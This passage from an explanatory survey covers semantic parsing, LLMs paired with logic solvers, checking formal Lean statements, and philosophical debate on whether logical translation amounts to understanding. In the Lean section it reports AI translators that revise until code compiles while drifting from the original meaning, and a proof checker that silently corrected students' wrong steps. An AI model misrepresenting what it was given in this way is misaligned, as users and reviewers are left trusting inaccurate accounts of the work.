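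Some questions have no good query at all, for example because they contradict themselves or ask for something the database lacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, made 1,800 flawed questions by altering questions from Spider and BIRD, and tested 16 models on both the altered and the original versions. In one test, the prompt gave no warning. In the others, it told the model either that the question might contain an error or that it definitely did:

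| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected, no warning | 49% | 42% | 27% |
| Flaws detected, "may contain an error" | 67% | 72% | 71% |
| Flaws detected, "contains an error" | 85% | 93% | 92% |
| Originals judged valid, "may contain an error" | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Originals judged valid, "contains an error" | 58% | 32% | 70% |

Without a warning, even the best of the 16 models missed half of the flaws. A mild warning helped all three models in the table and only modestly increased how often they rejected sound questions, with almost no increase for Gemini. The stronger warning made them reject many sound questions, which suggests that they were partly relying on the warning instead of examining the question. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the benchmark counts every original question as valid and audits have found ambiguous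 questions in BIRD.

When a request has only a few readings, a system can answer all of them. Xu and colleagues had a model first list the readings of a request, then answer each one in a separate call and show identical results only once. For the shop's manager, the reply would be three customers in November and two in the past 30 days. Compared with giving a single answer, the method increased the share of open requests for which every reading was answered by 29 to 63 percentage points. It also saved the user a turn in many conversations, because a system that asks which reading is meant has to wait for a reply before it can answer. The method doesn't help when the model doesn't detect that a request has more than one reading.

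### Language models with solvers

The same division of labour works for reasoning problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how a language model translates the problem into a formal language and a *solver* works out the answer. A solver is a program that searches for logical consequences or for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, are early examples.

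Consider the premises "Everyone who passed the exam had studied" and "Dana had not studied". A correct translation is:

∀x (passed(x) → studied(x))

¬studied(dana)

Suppose a problem states that everyone who passed had studied, and that Dana did not study. If the language model translates this correctly, the solver proves that Dana did not pass. If the model reverses the first statement, so that everyone who studied passed, the solver reports that Dana's result is unknown. Both answers follow from the formulas the solver received.

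LINC reduces such errors by translating each problem several times and taking a majority vote on the answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. If each of three translations has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

However, independence is a strong assumption. In tests by Sullutrone and colleagues, when at least five models each favoured one reading of an ambiguous question, 94% of them favoured the same one. Voting can remove occasional mistakes but confirms any that most of the translations share.

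Later language models became much better at answering reasoning problems directly. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) examined whether solvers still helped once models such as GPT-4o were available. Solvers helped on problems that require repeated backtracking, such as drawing up a timetable, where one tries an arrangement, finds a conflict, undoes some choices and tries again. A solver can do this thousands of times while keeping an exact record of its choices. Step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language was better for short deductions and for problems that depend on unstated knowledge. If the text says that Dana was in a coma all term, a language model can infer that she did not study, but a solver can do so only if someone adds the premise that people in a coma cannot study.

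Translation also depends on how familiar the model is with the notation. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) found that small models often produced invalid code for solvers whose languages are rare in training data, although fine-tuning improved the models significantly. The solver rejects invalid code, so these failures are at least visible.

These comparisons do not show whether solvers still improve accuracy for the strongest reasoning models of 2026, which write out their reasoning at length before answering and can do much of their own backtracking. Solvers are most likely to still help on problems that can be stated briefly and clearly but take a long search to solve. On easy problems, a solver saves little reasoning and adds a translation step that can go wrong.

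### Proofs checked by a machine

Mathematics is the best case for formal methods because it has long searches and comparatively clear statements. In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a project that introduces mathematicians to Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

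The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't certify that the formal statement is the theorem in the paper. One might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, and the mistake would come to light when nobody could prove it. Other mistakes leave a statement that is true but trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) has a maximum:

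| Version | Formula | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | K is not empty, and ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes |
| K may be empty | ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x) | no |
| "Some" and "every" swapped | ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x) | yes, trivially |

(In the first row, "K is not empty" is an assumption of the theorem.)

The third version requires only that every point has some point at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. LUNAR's notation avoided the same confusion between "every" and "some". Lean would accept a proof of the third version just as it would accept a proof of the first.

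In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. When a translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, they used two language models to check whether it meant the same as the original. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, and 131 passed this check. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the agent's compiled translations differed in meaning from the textbook statement.

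Lean's error messages contributed to the problem of translations that compile but are unfaithful. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them as faithful. When the model could read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising until its code compiles may change the meaning along the way.

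*LeanSide* (2026) found the same effect in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, where students most needed an accurate reading. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not accept the step as written, so the translator corrected it without being asked.

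Newer models translate much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. Over 94% of each model's translations compiled. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's 227 translations, compared with 21% of its own. Of the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, a review attributed only four to a translation error. The true rate of faithful translation may therefore be higher than 83%, but nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus also helped review its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

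As translators improve, the alarms of an imperfect judge become less informative. Suppose that a share e of the translations that compile are wrong, and that the judge rejects a share f of the faithful ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose f and m are both 10%. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the rejected ones are actually wrong, but if only 1% of all translations are wrong, that share falls to 8%. Someone checking a very good system's rejected translations will therefore spend most of their time on false alarms.

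The Lean code may also not cover a paper's main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think Lean had checked the main proof.

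Even an expert can find a formal statement hard to check. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A proof would be weaker evidence when an error could make the statement trivial.

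Most theorems need far less human checking than database queries do. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a mathematician who has checked that line can let Lean check the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof. A database query has no comparable proof, so someone has to check that the whole query matches what the user meant, and each new question needs a new query.

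## Is translating a sentence into logic the same as understanding it?

People disagree about whether a system that writes the right query for a question has understood the question. Those who think it has could mean several things. The strongest claim is that understanding a sentence is simply having its logical form. A weaker one is that anyone who understands a sentence, human or machine, must produce something like a logical form along the way. The weakest is that writing correct logical forms is good evidence of understanding.

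### Meaning as a procedure

Woods, who designed LUNAR, came close to the boldest claim with his theory of *procedural semantics*. He started from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's notion of truth conditions, which are the conditions that must hold for a sentence to be true. Carnap's conditions were abstract, and Woods turned them into procedures a computer could carry out. In this theory, the meaning of "S10046 contains silicon" is the procedure that determines whether it is true, and the meaning of a question is the procedure that computes its answer.

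A question therefore has a meaning before anyone runs its procedure. Woods's program for airline schedules translated questions such as "What flights go from Boston to Washington?" even though it had no flight data.

However, if the meaning is the procedure itself, replacing LUNAR's lookup program with a faster one would change the meaning of "contain". People also understand "It rained here exactly a million years ago" without any way to check it. A defender could answer that the meaning is the condition a procedure tests for, not its particular steps. But that is Carnap's original idea, and it makes the procedure just one way of writing the condition down.

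The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more basic objection in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). He argued that translating one code into another does not explain what either code means. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) lists this as Fodor's campaign against AI and procedural semantics. With a good enough rule book, someone who knows neither Hungarian nor Finnish could translate between them and still have no idea what the sentences were about. LUNAR likewise turns English into (CONTAIN S10046 SI02). Translating that formula into the computer's basic instructions doesn't explain its meaning either, because those instructions concern the computer's memory and not the moon.

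The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird replied the same year in "What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics", and Fodor responded with "In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird" (1979). Johnson-Laird defended procedural semantics as a theory of what people do mentally when they understand a sentence. Such a theory can be correct without explaining how words refer to things. But this defence supports only the weaker claim that translation is a step in understanding, and something else must still connect the translation to the world.

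*The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, a reply to a later attack by Fodor and Lepore, offers a more practical defence of symbolic representations and mentions successes in machine translation and information extraction. Those successes show that the representations are useful, which is compatible with Fodor's objection.

### What a database adds

Checking the formula against a database of facts does not supply the missing connection. In LUNAR, the symbol S10046 leads only to entries in a table. If someone consistently renamed every rock sample as a soup and every element as an ingredient, the program would go through the same steps, and nothing inside the computer would distinguish soups from moon rocks. The table is about rocks because chemists measured the rocks and someone recorded the results.

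The problem is smaller when the user is talking about a record. If someone asks a program to cancel a meeting and it deletes the calendar entry, the entry is more or less what the user wanted to change. A database system can therefore deal directly with bookings and bank balances, but only indirectly with rocks, mountains and people.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Language models face a similar objection. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

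M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of *communicative intents*, the things speakers use those expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. A collection of text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach a system meaning.

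They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, but when A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something B used to write, such as "Cool idea, great job!" It has never encountered a coconut and could not pick one out. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

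The story has proved a poor prediction of what language models would be able to write. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Michael (2020) reports in *To Dissect an Octopus* that GPT-3 could already produce reasonable advice with some careful prompting. But Michael also points out that the story was meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to serve as a test. If the argument is read as a claim about behaviour, it implies only that some test would eventually expose the octopus, which is hard to confirm or refute.

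Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. In one of their examples, most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but it could also be a barcode, an object larger than a house, or a scent used by intelligent ants. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so knowing the word must involve knowing something else, roughly that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. According to this *conceptual role* theory, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its connections to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Text contains evidence of those connections because people with those concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity.

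The theory works better for "postage stamp" than for "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that base meaning on inference require some interaction with the world. So the octopus could have learned a good deal about meaning from the cable, but not everything.

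Another reply is that a system can inherit reference from other speakers. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having observed it because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's writing may refer to things in the same way. If so, LUNAR's symbols could also refer to rocks, through the chemists who labelled them. In a 2022 survey, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

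### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied part of the dispute mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Text often indicates that two expressions have the same value, as when programmers write tests asserting that a piece of code gives a certain result. The researchers imagine an ideal learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

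The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value in every context. To interpret "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the list to represent the meaning. It gets the same position for "3+1" and a different one for "2+3", so it can tell which expressions are equivalent without being told what a number is.

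The learner can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a language has a hidden number M, and its programs check whether some number n is less than M. The learner asks about n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the check is true each time. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, which would give different results for n = 1,001. However many numbers the learner tries, if the check is always true, it can't tell whether M is infinite or just larger than all of them.

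This proves that assertions are not always enough, but the standard is very high because the learner must be right in infinitely many cases. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. A person who could check only one value of n at a time would have the same difficulty with the unlimited version. Merrill and colleagues expect a similar limit for natural language but say they have not proved one.

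### Would the argument favour semantic parsing?

Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks such as semantic parsing from their argument, because the training data can contain more than linguistic form. But language models can learn from such data too. ReViSQL, for example, learned partly from the results of running its queries. Stanford linguist Chris Potts pointed out in a 2023 Luohan Academy interview that models were already learning from sensory information and human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller's argument about systems trained only on text therefore no longer applies directly to many current models.

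A formal notation does not help by itself either. Bender and Koller argue that meaning cannot be just a relation between sentences and semantic graphs, because a system could learn to produce the graphs from form alone. By their argument, a parser that produces AMR graphs would understand no more than the octopus in their thought experiment. A parser with a database gains whatever connection the database has to the world. If the argument is sound, it is a reason to connect systems to the world, but not to prefer logic to other notations.

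### Programs that stand for a world

A stronger case for translation requires formulas that do more than look up records. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose that people understand a sentence by translating it into mental code that builds, updates or queries a model of a situation, and that they think by running the model. They separate language from thought partly because infants can reason about objects and other people's goals before they can talk.

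One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. The computer model gives each player a strength, drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. It also gives each player a laziness between 0 and 1, which affects how often the player fails to pull at full strength. In the story, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. Codex translated the story into conditions and a question about a newcomer, Gabe, into a query. Slightly simplified, the code is:

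```
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

The computer simulates tournaments with random players and discards any tournament that breaks one of the conditions. Gabe beat Josh in 23.9% of the 1,000 it kept. New information changes the model's conclusions. If Gabe then beats Josh, he is probably strong if Josh is rarely lazy, but the win is weaker evidence of Gabe's strength if Josh often slacks off.

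This is much closer to ordinary understanding than finding S10046 in a table, because a sentence about one match affects what the system infers about the players and about matches that have not happened. It also fits the conceptual role theory, since "strong" gets its content from its connections to winning and laziness. Fodor's objection still applies, because "strength" is a number that the researchers chose to call strength. Wong and colleagues connect other programs to physics simulators and graphics software, which gives words more to connect to, but the word "cup" is still connected to a simulated cup rather than a real one.

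*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) later compared a version of this approach with people. A language model wrote a new program for each of a series of stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read the same stories, judged the athletes' qualities and predicted results. In the most demanding of three experiments, the stories included new facts that other participants had suggested as reasons to change a prediction, so the researchers could not have planned for all of them in advance. In every experiment, the system matched human judgements better than the same language model did without programs, whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step.

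The result supports the idea that people use structured models to reason about uncertain situations. It is weaker evidence that people need such models to understand language, since the study covered only sports stories and a system can match human judgements without working as people do. The result also counts against the claim that understanding a sentence consists of translating it. The system first turns sentences into expressions whose functions are not yet defined, so it has a formula for each sentence but cannot yet work out what follows from them. The language model then describes the relevant background in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and uses the description to write the definitions.

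### Structure that nobody built in

If understanding requires logical structure, a language model that understands must have developed some without anyone building it in. The model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the context. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that "play" has different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play". Researchers look for structure in these numbers with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the sentence from the numbers.

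Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used this method to look for semantic roles, or who did what to whom. They trained four small language models to predict words in Wikipedia articles. They then gave the models sentences such as "The dog took a long walk in the park" with questions such as "Who took a walk?", and the probe had to find where the answer began and ended. The table shows the average F1 for the overlap with the correct answers:

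| Model size, in weights | Random network with probe | Network trained on text, with probe | Whole network trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

(The sizes leave out the weights that represent individual words and positions.)

The random network shows how much the probe can learn without help from the language model. For the largest model, learning to predict text accounts for

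(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) ≈ 0.47

or about half of the improvement that full training on the task gives. Even very small models therefore pick up some information about roles from text alone.

These figures may overstate the effect, because the representations of individual words could still change while the probe was learning. Those changes cannot explain the whole effect, since "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" contain the same words and the network's other layers have to distinguish them. In a stricter test, the researchers let only the probe and the symbol between question and sentence change. Training on text still had a statistically significant effect in the two larger models.

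A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Yao and Koller found in 2022 that parsers' decoders did not use some of the structure that the encoders had captured. A better test of use is to disable part of a network and measure the effect. When Griffiths and Musolesi disabled neurons associated with time expressions before training on the task, answers to questions about time got worse at every model size. Disabling neurons associated with the doer of an action made the two smaller models worse but improved the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, but repeated runs with other models showed a similar change with size. Unlike an AMR graph, which marks the doer with its arg0 label, larger models apparently do not keep the doer in one fixed place.

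The evidence suggests that a model can learn who did what to whom without a built-in logical form, which fits the finding that adding AMR to the prompt or the training data rarely helps. Understanding still plausibly requires tracking these relations in some way, but not necessarily in logical form. The models in the study were also tiny, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 track these relations.

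Probing cannot settle the dispute over text and meaning either, because the two sides could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model understands. Piantadosi and Hill hold that relations between a system's internal states give it meaning, so a probe examines the right thing. Bender and Koller mention earlier evidence that BERT had learned about semantic roles, but they regard such structure as only a reflection of meaning.

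### What formulas leave out

Vague words have no exact boundary, but a formula often needs one. In the tug-of-war example, Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60 and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. About 31% of players in the model have a strength above 60. The formula counts a player at 61 as pretty strong but not one at 59, a distinction no English speaker would make. Wong and colleagues admit that such choices are arbitrary. Language models can represent differences of degree without a cut-off, and Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that the models' word representations capture scales such as small to big.

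Logical forms also tend to leave out *implicature*, which is what a speaker suggests without stating. "Some of the players were lazy" suggests that not all of them were, but the usual formula for "some" is also true if all were lazy. Adding "not all" to the formula would be a mistake, because the speaker can continue "in fact, they all were" without contradiction. In the tug-of-war story, "Even working as a team, Lio and Alex still could not beat Josh!" suggests that the two worked well together. The code records the result but not this suggestion.

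Figurative language is harder still. Calling Josh a bulldozer could mean that he is strong, that he is hard to stop, or both, but a parser with one fixed entry for "bulldozer" would translate the sentence as saying that he is a machine. Bender and Koller give the example of a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon", which means posing with a hand inside the coat. A formula can express the request once someone has worked out what it means, but that takes knowledge of portraits of Napoleon.

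Woods's 1978 list of unsolved problems included omitted words, badly formed sentences and choosing the most plausible interpretation. Language models now handle much of this when they translate a sentence into code. To do so, they must use context and general knowledge to determine what the formula should contain, so much of the understanding takes place before the formula exists.

### Logical forms as a test

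The claim that logical forms provide a useful test is stronger. To write a correct query for "Which company supplies every department?", a system must interpret "every" correctly and connect it to the right relation. A tester can run the query on several invented databases to rule out a lucky answer. A vague reply like the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" would fail this test.

Success at translating sentences into logic is good evidence that a system has grasped the conditions under which an answer is right, at least for the kinds of sentence in the test. It is not evidence that the system knows what a company is, or that it would notice a hint or a joke. Failure is harder to interpret, because the system may just not know the notation. Bender and Koller recommend testing a system on several different tasks, since a sentence's conventional meaning stays the same across tasks. If a system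 writes the right query and can also explain in ordinary words what would change the answer, that is better evidence of understanding than the query alone.
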